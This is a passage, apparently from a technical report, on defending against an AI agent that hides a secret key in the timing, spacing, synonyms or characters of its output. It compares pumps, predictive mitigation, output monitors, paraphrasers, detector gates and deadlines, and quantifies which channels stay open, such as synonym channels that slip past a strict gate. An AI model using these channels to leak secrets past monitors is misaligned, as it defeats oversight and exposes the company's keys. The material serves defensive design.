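The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a less rigid method for military computers. A system with a low security level often has to send messages to one with a high level, and it needs acknowledgements to know whether each message arrived or must be resent. A rogue program on the high side can hide secrets in the timing of those acknowledgements.

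Kang and Moskowitz designed a device called the Pump that sits between the low side and the high side. It stores incoming messages in a buffer and acknowledges them itself, so the low side normally doesn't have to wait for the high side. A full buffer would reopen the channel, because the Pump could then accept a new message only when the high side removed an old one. The Pump prevents this by matching its average acknowledgement time to the high side's recent average, and it adds exponentially distributed random delays.

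A sender who wants to fill the buffer has to slow the high side down. That raises the average, which slows the Pump's acknowledgements and therefore the low side, so every further signal takes longer. Kang and Moskowitz estimated that the capacity falls from at most 1/O to at most 1/(nO), where O is the shortest possible acknowledgement time and n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. If O is 0.01 seconds and n is 50, the limit drops from 100 bits per second to 2. Legitimate traffic hardly slows down, because the Pump's average speed follows that of the receiving system. Kang and Moskowitz argued that the limit should also hold for a sender who signals through the average itself, but left a full analysis for later. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), who included both inventors, modelled the Pump as a communication channel.

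The design suits an agent that has access to secrets and receives documents from an outside supplier, who needs to know only that each one arrived. It suits chat answers less well, because the text itself goes to the less trusted side. An assistant could set its release rate from a moving average of the model's speed, but the sender could then signal by changing the average.

### Predictive mitigation

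*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a method that caps the total leak while letting the release schedule adapt. The method places a component around a program without analyzing how the program works. The component predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them at the predicted times. When a prediction is wrong, it switches to a slower schedule. An observer who knows the rules can work out every release time from the wrong predictions alone, so only those carry information.

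A simple version starts with an interval q between releases and doubles it after each miss. By the time N misses have happened, at least q(1 + 2 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹) = q(2ᴺ − 1) seconds have passed. In a run of T seconds, the number of misses is therefore limited:

N ≤ log₂(T/q + 1)

Each miss can happen at no more than T/q release times, or not at all, so it reveals at most log₂(T/q + 1) bits. Multiplying the two gives a limit on the total leak:

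leak ≤ [log₂(T/q + 1)]² bits

If q is 0.1 seconds and the system runs for a day, T/q is 864,000. At most 19 misses can occur, and each reveals at most 19.7 bits, so the total is at most about 375 bits. The channel with two delays could send about 600,000 bits in the same time. A sender who used all 19 misses would also stretch the interval to more than 14 hours, which someone would notice.

A total of 375 bits is still more than a 256-bit key. To stay within the earlier budget of 64 bits a day, the company could allow three misses, which would reveal at most 59 bits and increase the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. After the third miss, it would have to stop the service until the next day. Returning to the short interval whenever the model caught up would be a mistake, because it would give the sender new misses to use.

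The limit applies to total leakage over a long run, so it gives little assurance about a single sensitive bit, as Sun and Xiao point out. One miss can be enough to reveal that bit. Wei, Harris and colleagues also found that predictive mitigation protects the secrets of general-purpose programs insufficiently and unevenly. Some secret inputs still suffer the worst leakage, and it is hard to predict which ones, so the limit doesn't guarantee that a particular customer's secret is safe.

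### What encrypted traffic gives away

Most research on the timing and size of model output concerns accidental leaks to an eavesdropper. In 2024, many assistants sent each token in its own packet, so the packet's size revealed the token's length in characters. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from sequences of token lengths, using each sentence as context for the next. They accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Cloudflare, which relays traffic to many AI services, responded by adding random padding to each token.

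McDonald and Bar Or then tested 28 models to see whether an eavesdropper could recognize a topic without reconstructing any text. They asked each model about the legality of money laundering in 100 different phrasings, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and times of the encrypted packets. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% when a classifier finds every conversation on the topic without a false alarm. The score exceeded 98% for 17 of the models.

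They also tried three defences. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and the defences were unusually ineffective on it.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |

Batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested this way. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent nearly 18 tokens at a time, and they projected that an eavesdropper could still identify 5% of its conversations on the topic without false alarms. The fake packets typically doubled or tripled traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after the two researchers reported the problem. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably too small to exploit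 with current techniques, although better techniques could change that.

Deployed defences often fail simply because software between the vendor and the user removes them. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common setups for AI applications and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Those chatbots both batch and pad their text. Many other companies build their own chatbots on a vendor's model, and their software receives the protected text, unpacks it and streams it to the customer one token at a time.

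Passing text on token by token undoes the vendor's batching. When GPT-4o's text arrived in the vendor's own batches, an eavesdropper could identify a conversation's topic, out of ten medical topics, 73% of the time, compared with 92% when a chatbot passed the text on token by token. Across the setups they attacked, Zhang and colleagues recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. They explain that padding is rare because it changes the standard message format, which common frameworks don't support and which can break existing applications. A normalizer must therefore adjust timing and size last, just before the text leaves the company's control.

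The overall pattern of traffic can reveal information, as individual packets can. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models and computed 168 features of the traffic, including its volume, rate, bursts and idle periods. A classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and the type of request, out of six, 76.7% of the time. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy, and such tasks remained recognizable from one agent's traffic alone. A defence that equalizes only packet sizes leaves most of these features unchanged.

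### Delays that other customers can see

Delays can also reveal what someone else has asked. To save work, servers cache their calculations for the beginnings of recent prompts. A new prompt with the same beginning gets its first token sooner, so an attacker can test a guess about another customer's text by sending it as a prompt and measuring the delay.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) hide this difference while keeping the cache. Their software counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive beginning. By default, it lets the first one through at normal speed. If others quickly follow, it delays the first token to match a slow response without the cache, at about the 97th percentile. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a normal first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. Delaying every sensitive request would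 have made everyone wait the longer time.

Yan and Zhang also explain why delaying only the first token isn't enough. The model keeps writing during the delay, so the next few tokens would pile up and then arrive in a burst that reveals the delay. Mirage therefore delays every token by the same amount. Even an attacker who knew the design and took 20 measurements per guess could barely distinguish the two cases, and Yan and Zhang put the remaining leak at no more than about 0.06 bits per request. Mirage doesn't hide the number of tokens in the answer.

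However, a cache hit also speeds up the requests queued behind it, because servers usually start on the next request as soon as they finish the current one. When Sun and Xiao measured this on an idle server, finding a 1,024-token text in the cache made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore send a guess together with a few ordinary requests and time only the ordinary ones. Sun and Xiao measured the attacker's *advantage*, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. Even against an ideal defence that made the guess itself look exactly like an uncached request, the advantage was 0.96 to 0.99 out of a possible 1. They didn't test Mirage, but it also lets the server move on to other work immediately, so it probably has the same weakness.

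Random delays reduced the advantage to 0.1 only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the difference they were hiding, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. On an idle server, predictive mitigation kept the advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and cached answers arrived only 10 to 12 milliseconds later than they would have if every customer had a separate cache. With other customers' traffic on the server, it could guarantee an advantage of 0.1 or less in only two of eight settings, and doing so added more than half a second of delay.

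A fixed schedule also has to be very precise. Sun and Xiao gave each step of the server's work a fixed duration. The chip ran faster after a rest and so overran its time less often, which gave the attacker an advantage of 0.98 with no safety margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. In a repeat of the experiment, no step ran late, but differences of about 10 microseconds in the release timer still gave the attacker an advantage of up to 0.57.

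A deliberate sender can use the same queue. Tampered software or a long stretch of unnecessary reasoning can keep the server busy and slow other customers' answers, and one of those customers may be the accomplice. Lampson described this load channel in 1973. Putting a deadline only on answers from the assistant with the key would leave the channel open. To close it, the company must either release answers to all of that server's customers on a schedule or give the assistant its own server.

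### Why a cooperating sender is harder to stop

A defence that works against an eavesdropper may do little against two accomplices. An eavesdropper can only use differences that already exist, and needs thousands of sample conversations to learn what they mean. Accomplices agree on the meaning in advance, and the sender can make the differences as large as necessary. For example, if the added noise hides accidental differences of 20 milliseconds, the sender can use a difference of two seconds instead.

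The two kinds of study also measure different things. Even a perfect classifier extracts at most one bit when it decides whether a conversation is about money laundering. The sender with two delays fits 96 bits into a single 500-token answer, even though it was already working with batches of five tokens, the size that removed most of the accidental risk for most models in McDonald and Bar Or's tests.

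If an accidental signal survives a defence, a sender who can control the same feature should be able to get at least as much information past the defence. A tester can measure this amount by building an encoder and decoder for the timing, as Metere did for the gaps between messages, but a leakage budget should be based on the number of possible schedules.

### What the wait costs

The 500-token answer shows the drawback most clearly. A model writing 50 tokens per second finishes it in ten seconds. The table excludes the time the model needs to read the question, and its last column covers the case where the accomplice is the customer.

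| Method | First text | Complete answer | Bits in the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary streaming, five tokens at a time | 0.1 s | 10 s | 96 with two delays, more with a precise clock |
| fixed rate of 40 tokens per second, starting after 1 s | 1 s | 13.4 s | at most 6.7 |
| whole answer at a 15-second deadline | 15 s | 15 s | at most 1 |

In the second row, the normalizer sends five tokens every 0.125 seconds, slightly more slowly than the model writes, so its reserve grows. The model can stall for 0.9 seconds at the beginning and 3.4 seconds by the end without causing a missed release. The customer waits an extra second for the first words, but then the text appears faster than most people read. If unintentional stalls often outlast the reserve, the company has to start later or send more slowly, because every missed release cuts off the rest of a customer's answer.

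With the deadline, the complete answer arrives only 1.6 seconds later than it would at the fixed rate, but the customer looks at an empty screen for the full 15 seconds. The deadline also has to allow for the longest permitted reasoning. If the model may write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before this answer, it could need 50 seconds in total, so the deadline would have to be about a minute, even for questions that need little reasoning. The company can shorten the deadline by limiting the reasoning.

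Bandwidth matters less. At McDonald and Bar Or's average of 4.52 characters per token, the whole answer has about 2,300 characters, so even padding every shorter answer to that length uses little bandwidth. Neither schedule requires extra computation from the model, only some memory to hold finished text.

For a company that paraphrases complete answers, a deadline is less of a drawback than it appears from the table, because its customers already do without streaming. But the paraphraser also needs time. If it works twice as fast as the model, it finishes this answer after exactly 15 seconds, which leaves no margin, so a deadline of 20 seconds would be more realistic.

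## Deciding the order of steps and when to intervene

The steps described so far affect one another. A paraphraser that takes five seconds delays the earliest possible release by five seconds. A search for leaked keys misses a key with a zero-width space in the middle unless the character clean-up has already run. A company therefore has to choose the order of the steps and which answers each one applies to.

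### What has to run before what

Character clean-up comes first so that every later step works on the text a reader would see. The search for known secrets comes next, before any rewording, because a paraphraser might spell out a password in words that the search doesn't recognize.

The text needs a second pass through the formatting step after the paraphraser. The first pass removed the sender's spacing and bullet marks, so the paraphraser can't copy them. But the paraphraser adds its own formatting, and a sender with a copy of it can word a draft so that the paraphrase is more likely to use asterisks than hyphens. A second pass changes all the bullets to hyphens. It also makes the remaining capacity easier to limit, because log₂ N depends on the number of possible final outputs, and a paraphraser that runs last can produce almost any text. The substitution table should run after the paraphraser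 for the same reason, so that "sizeable" becomes "large" whichever model wrote it.

Padding comes after the text is final. Release comes last because the other steps take longer on some texts than others. If the paraphraser takes two seconds longer on one draft than another, only a release schedule that allows for the slowest permitted case will hide the difference.

### A monitor with ten stages

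Metere's monitor, published in May 2026, combines most of these steps. All outgoing text from an agent passes through one checkpoint, where the stages run in this order:

| Stage | What it does | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| canonicalizer | removes invisible characters, replaces look-alikes, sorts record fields | enforced |
| secret search | blocks passwords, keys and values tagged as sensitive | enforced |
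| entropy scanner | estimates how many bits random-looking strings could hold | log only |
| replay check | flags messages that repeat an earlier one with cosmetic changes | log only |
| noise injector | standardizes runs of spaces and punctuation marks | log only |
| substitution table | standardizes synonyms, contractions, and active and passive sentences | log only |
| model rewriter | rephrases the message | off unless a company enables it |
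| random delay | holds each message for a random time | log only |
| rate limits and pacing | limits volume and spaces messages out | log only |
| cover traffic | sends filler messages | off |

A stage can pass a message, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. Rewrites build on each other, delays add up, and a cancellation is final. The scanner and the replay check run before the stages that change wording and punctuation, so they measure what the sender tried to send. The canonicalizer doesn't run again after the model rewriter, which leaves the gap described above.

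The monitor keeps a separate bit budget for each destination. The budget refills at a set rate, and each message uses up the number of bits the scanner estimates it could hide. A base64 string of n characters counts as 6n bits, so at 64 bits a day, one 22-character identifier would use up more than two days' budget. Once the budget is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Metere overestimates on purpose, so a harmless attachment can also exhaust the budget. However, the scanner looks for random-looking strings, so it probably counts few bits for a message that hides them in its choice of synonyms and reads like ordinary prose. Deducting the logarithm of the number of possible outputs for every message would avoid this.

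Metere tested the monitor by running 20 trials per channel, each with a new random secret, under the default settings and again with every tested stage enforced.

| Channels | Default settings | Full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| zero-width and tag characters, variation selectors, direction controls, look-alikes, field order | closed | closed |
| spacing, punctuation, synonyms, base64 strings | fully open | closed |
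| gaps between messages | not tested | closed |

On average, the default settings removed 60.2% of the hidden information and full enforcement removed all of it. The caption refers to eleven channels, but the printed results cover ten. The paper lists whitespace among the things the canonicalizer standardizes, so it is odd that spacing still carried its full message while the canonicalizer was running. A company that installed the monitor and relied on that description would have left the spacing channel open.

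The default settings did log every attack. Metere accepts the gap between the two settings in order to have no false positives at installation, and recommends enforcing the remaining stages for each destination after observing its normal traffic. But he reports no trials with harmless messages, so it isn't clear how many the monitor would flag, or how many it would damage under full enforcement.

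Rounding the send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Pacing, which keeps messages at least one fixed interval apart, reduced the measured leak to zero against a sender who tried to send faster than that. A slower sender could still signal by skipping an interval, since the receiver would see the longer gap. Filler messages would hide the gap, but they are off by default.

Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the monitor, and he tested it against a fixed set of encoders that didn't adapt to it. He left the model rewriter out of the test because its output varies from run to run, so the perfect score for synonyms comes from the substitution table alone.

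### Rewriting only what a detector flags

Full enforcement changes harmless messages too. A detector gate avoids much of this by rewriting only the answers the detector flags. Dimgba and Williams measured how much protection the gate loses.

Two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, wrote 160 answers of about 64 or 256 tokens on ten topics. Each of the 104 answers that could hold a message in all three channels had three versions, one with bits hidden in the token choices, one in synonyms and one in invisible characters. The token channel carried one bit per token, the synonym channel carried one to four bits per answer, and the invisible characters carried eight bits per answer.

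The detector used a statistical classifier that combined 17 measures of each text, including how predictable it was according to two small models. Dimgba and Williams tested the detector on topics that were not in its training data. Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, rewrote the flagged answers. A separate scanner sent any text with suspicious invisible characters to a clean-up program. Dimgba and Williams compared rewriting every answer with rewriting only those flagged by a loose gate, tuned for the best balance between missed messages and false alarms, or by a strict gate, tuned to flag about 1% of clean answers.

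| Out of 104 | Always on | Loose gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| clean answers changed | 104 | 35 | 1 |

"Stopped" means that the receiver didn't get the complete message. The rewriter was the same throughout, so the differences come from the detector. The strict gate flagged one synonym message in 104 and one clean answer in 104, so for this channel it did no better than flagging answers at random. Given a random synonym message and a random clean answer, the detector rated the message more suspicious 73% of the time, compared with 99% for token choices.

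This weakness is hard to see from the whole system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The system scored 0.893, but a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.857, because three quarters of the test texts contained messages.

A gate stops some messages and lets the rest through intact, rather than weakening all of them. If a share m of the messages gets through and each holds b bits, the sender transmits an average of m × b bits per answer, provided the receiver can tell which answers arrived intact. A few check bits are enough for that. For the tomato answer with its twenty synonyms, the strict gate would let through an average of 19.8 bits and the loose gate 6.2. To meet the earlier budget of 0.064 bits per answer, the system would have to stop 99.7% of the messages. These figures are rough because the test messages were much shorter and an answer with twenty altered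 synonyms may be easier to detect.

Having the rewriter sample its words randomly didn't help. It rewrote each of 104 synonym messages three times, and 10 of the 312 rewritten messages survived. Seven of the 104 survived at least one of the three attempts, and a sender who can repeat a message also gets several chances to get it through.

#### Senders that change channels

A gate that works well against one channel and badly against another gives a sender a reason to switch. Dimgba and Williams simulated this with 48 of the answers over four rounds. Half the senders started with token choices and half with synonyms, and after each round they learned whether the complete message had arrived. The simulation's loose gate rewrote an answer if at least five of its ten detectors flagged it.

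In the first round, 10 bits got through in total. By the last round, senders that switched channels after a failure got 19 bits through when the rewriter was deterministic and 20 when it was random. Senders that stayed in one channel but tried other codes got 12 through, and those that changed nothing got 10. Every success used synonyms, so most of the gain came from senders that started with token choices, failed and switched to synonyms.

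With the deterministic rewriter, 12 of 48 messages arrived in the last round with switching and 6 without, a difference that could be chance. The study made 27 such comparisons for each outcome, and none was statistically significant after correction for that number. This one had an adjusted p-value of 0.13, against a threshold of 0.05. The detectors had trained on most of the same answers, and 28 of the 48 offered only one usable synonym code, which limited what the other senders could try. It is still plausible that switching helps, though a sender who knew about the weakness would start with synonyms and never need to switch.

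#### What happened to clean answers

The gate in the simulation rewrote 16 of the 48 clean answers. Dimgba and Williams compared embeddings of the original and delivered texts, where a similarity of 1 means no difference. With the deterministic rewriter, the rewritten answers had an average similarity of 0.960 and a minimum of 0.924. The average for all 48 answers, including the 32 that the gate left unchanged, was 0.987.

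These numbers are a poor measure of whether the answers were still correct, because changing "12 days" to "21 days" may barely affect an embedding. The same Gemma model also wrote the text and supplied the embeddings, and no person compared the versions. The study didn't measure delay or the amount of computation used.

### Deciding which answers to rewrite

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day. It could read the key in the sessions behind 5,000 of them, and 100 of those answers hide part of the key in synonyms. At the rates that Dimgba and Williams measured, the choice of policy would have these effects:

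| Policy | Clean answers rewritten | Hidden messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| rewrite everything | 99,900 | 99 |
| loose gate | about 33,600 | 69 |
| strict gate | about 960 | 1 |
| rewrite everything from sessions with access to the key | 4,900 | 99 |

With the loose gate, only about one in 500 rewritten answers would contain a message. Any alarm has this problem when attacks are rare, as Axelsson showed for computer intrusions in 2000. Rewriting only the answers of senders that have had access to the key works better than either gate, because other senders can't leak it.

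This risk-based policy works only if the sender can't influence which answers get rewritten. If the company rewrote only long answers, a sender would write short ones. Software outside the agent therefore has to record what the agent reads. An agent that saves notes could carry the key into a later session, so any session that opens such a note has to count as having access to the key. If someone has trained a secret into the model's weights, every session has access to it.

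*NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) combines these policies in a defence against covert channels in network traffic that aims to preserve speed. It applies quick corrections, such as clearing unused bits in packet headers, to all the traffic it protects. It delays packets only on connections that fail two tests, a rough check of their timing in the network switch and then an exact statistical test in software. An operator can also limit the protection to servers with sensitive files. Xing and colleagues explain that using imperfect detectors to trigger countermeasures that reduce performance is a problem, because each false alarm slows down an innocent user.

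The detectors are still unreliable. *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* (Li and Song, 2026) found that existing ones either raised many false alarms on some kinds of traffic or missed some kinds of channel. The paper's system, Covadis, trains one program to create covert channels and another to disrupt them. It removed 67.7% of the information hidden in packet sizes, with 40.3% overhead, and 62.1% of the information hidden in timing, with 35.7% overhead. A key would therefore take roughly three times as long to leak.

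The character and layout steps add so little overhead that a company can apply them to every answer. The best basis for deciding when to paraphrase is whether the model has access to secrets. A detector can still help the company choose which sessions to investigate, because a false alarm there takes up an analyst's time but doesn't change a customer's answer.

### Changing the rules over time

A defender can also save effort by applying only some of the rules at any moment and changing the selection often. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* tested this with 50 covert channels in packet headers and one blocking rule for each. The sender and receiver could use a separate connection to find out which channels were open.

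When a fixed warden kept 95% of its rules permanently active, sending 400 packets of secret data took only 1% longer than with no warden, because the sender moved to the few channels that remained. When the warden instead kept only 40% of the rules active and chose a new random set every two seconds, the transfer took about 25% longer than against the fixed warden. The sender also needed up to 35% more packets, which makes the sender easier to notice. Changing the rules every two seconds used more computing power, but changing them every ten seconds used about as much as the fixed warden, and the transfer still took at least 20% longer. A sender that stuck to one channel would do worse, because the warden would block that channel 40% of the time. The transfer would then take 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as long as with no warden.

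*Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (Chourib, Wendzel and Mazurczyk, 2021) describes a warden that selects rules according to the traffic it observes. According to Dimgba and Williams, this worked better than changing the rules periodically. But such a warden may be easier to manipulate, because a sender can generate traffic to influence which rules it selects.

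Both the fixed and the randomly changing warden slowed the sender down without stopping the transfer. Slowing the sender is worthwhile on a fast network, where there isn't time to apply every rule. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* estimates that a processor core handling a million packets a second can apply about 30 rules to each. A text normalizer processes only a few kilobytes per answer, so it can easily apply all its formatting rules every time. If it standardized spacing in only 40% of answers, the 16 sentence breaks in the tomato answer would still carry 9.6 bits on average.

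The fixed warden's failure still shows the risk of relying on a list of known channels. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, note that network countermeasures are closely tied to particular hiding methods, which makes general ones hard to design. Changing the rules at random doesn't help with a channel that no rule covers, but regenerating the text from a fixed grammar does, at least for formatting.

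### When a step breaks

If a step crashes, the company can block the answer or send it without that step. In Metere's monitor, a crash in an enforced stage cancels the message, except that the monitor sends the original text if the model that rewrites it is unavailable. Metere had to build in the cancellation because the surrounding agent software ignores errors from add-ons, so that a faulty one can't stop all communication. If a stage had signaled danger by raising an error, the software would have let the message through.

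The tomato answer has 32 bits in its counted wording choices. If the paraphraser is unavailable for 1% of answers and the originals are sent instead, the average leak across all answers is 0.32 bits, five times the budget, even if every outage is an accident. A sender who can crash the paraphraser, perhaps with an extremely long draft, can leak all 32 bits at will.

Blocking an answer reveals at most one bit, namely whether the answer arrived. But each added step makes the service less reliable. If five steps each fail once in 1,000 answers, about five answers in 1,000 go missing, which is most of the seven allowed earlier.

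A better fallback for most services is a fixed sentence, such as "We will reply by tomorrow." The accomplice can still infer that something failed, so it counts towards the same allowance, but an honest customer knows what to expect. The substitution table is a weaker fallback for the paraphraser, because a sender who can force its use regains control of all the phrasing the table doesn't cover. If a detector gate fails, the normalizer should treat every answer as flagged. Where silence is dangerous, as with a medical alarm, the system should send a prewritten alert that doesn't depend on any of these steps.

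### The steps side by side

The table lists the steps in the order they should run. Unless stated otherwise, each figure is for one step on its own, applied to the tomato answer. The figures can't be added up because some steps cover the same choices.

| Step | Channels it closes | Bits left | Cost | Outputs to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recompute the tokens | token choices by tampered serving software | up to 26 | a trusted machine has to process each answer again | none, but it works only if the company can run the model |
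| clean the characters | invisible characters, look-alikes, apostrophes | 0 of 279 | almost none | joiners in Persian and some Indian scripts, needed direction marks, emoji sequences |
| restrict the content | choice of facts, examples and order | 5 with eight templates and four watering intervals | poor answers to unusual questions | advice that depends on the customer's situation |
| paraphrase | wording, including phrases on no list | about 3.6 in tests with six encoders, with no proven limit | a second model, a longer wait, some altered facts | code, quotations, legal terms |
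| substitute words | listed synonyms, spellings and sentence forms | 5 of 32 if five synonym pairs are missing | someone has to write and check the list | code, quotations, legal terms, names |
| standardize the layout and repeat the clean-up | spaces, line breaks, Markdown, field order | 0 of 34.5, plus up to 31 if the model chooses which words are bold | records and code must be complete first | indentation in code, lists whose order matters |
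| pad the length | message size, against an eavesdropper | 2 with four sizes, 0 with one | more data to send | none |
| release at a deadline | delays and gaps | at most 1 | 15 seconds without text for a 500-token answer | emergency alerts, live speech |
| keep a bit budget | none, but it limits the total from all of them | 64 a day in the example | busy customers may have to wait | emergency alerts |

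### An agent that sends email

Suppose the gardening company has an agent that answers customers by email. In some sessions the agent reads the 256-bit key, which the company replaces every day. The company accepts a leak of up to 64 bits a day.

An email has more places to hide data than a chat answer because it also has recipients, a subject line, technical headers, attachments and often a second copy of the text in HTML. Metere acknowledges that his text checkpoint can't reach this kind of data around a message. The company's mail server should therefore supply it. The server addresses the reply only to the customer who wrote, reuses the customer's subject line, writes the headers and generates the HTML copy from the finished text.

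Software outside the agent sorts replies by what the agent has read. If the session has opened the key, or a note from a session that opened it, the agent may only choose one of eight templates and one of four values for a slot in it, such as the number of days until delivery. The server sends the reply at the first full hour that is at least 30 minutes after the customer's email arrived. If no valid reply is ready by then, the server sends a standard sentence promising an answer later, so the agent can't signal by staying silent or being late. This leaves 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible outcomes, so each reply can carry at most 5.04 bits.

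Twelve such replies a day can carry 60.5 bits, and a thirteenth would exceed the limit. The company counts replies to all recipients together. From the thirteenth reply on, the server always sends the standard sentence, which carries no information, and an employee writes to the customer. If the company needs more automatic replies, it can reduce the number of possible outcomes per email. With only two, the same limit allows 64 emails a day.

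The agent's decision to open the key doesn't reveal the key, because the agent makes it before knowing what the key is.

In all other sessions, the agent may write freely. The normalizer still processes these emails in case the record of what the agent read is incomplete:

1. It cleans the characters and blocks the email if it contains a known key or password.
2. A paraphraser with access only to the draft rewords it, and a program checks that numbers, names and negations are unchanged.
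3. The substitution table runs, followed by the layout step and a second character clean-up.
4. The software removes links that aren't on the approved list, and accepts attachments only from the company's own collection.
5. An employee reads the final version and approves it, and the server sends it at the next full hour.

Zhao and colleagues also list sending email among the actions that need human confirmation, although they haven't tested their design. The employee has to see the exact text that will go out. A careful reader might notice an invented name or a wrong delivery date, but not a code hidden in the choice of companion plants. Approval also makes the timing harder to exploit, since the employee's schedule largely determines when the email goes out.

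If the paraphraser is down, the server holds a free-text email and tries again an hour later. If that fails too, it passes the customer's question to an employee. If the character clean-up or the search for secrets fails, the server sends no free text until someone has repaired the failed step. If the bit budget is unavailable, the server treats it as used up.

The company can follow Metere's advice and run the paraphraser in log-only mode at first, so employees can compare drafts with paraphrases and see what the paraphraser damages. The template rule should apply from the first day, because the key would otherwise be exposed during the trial.
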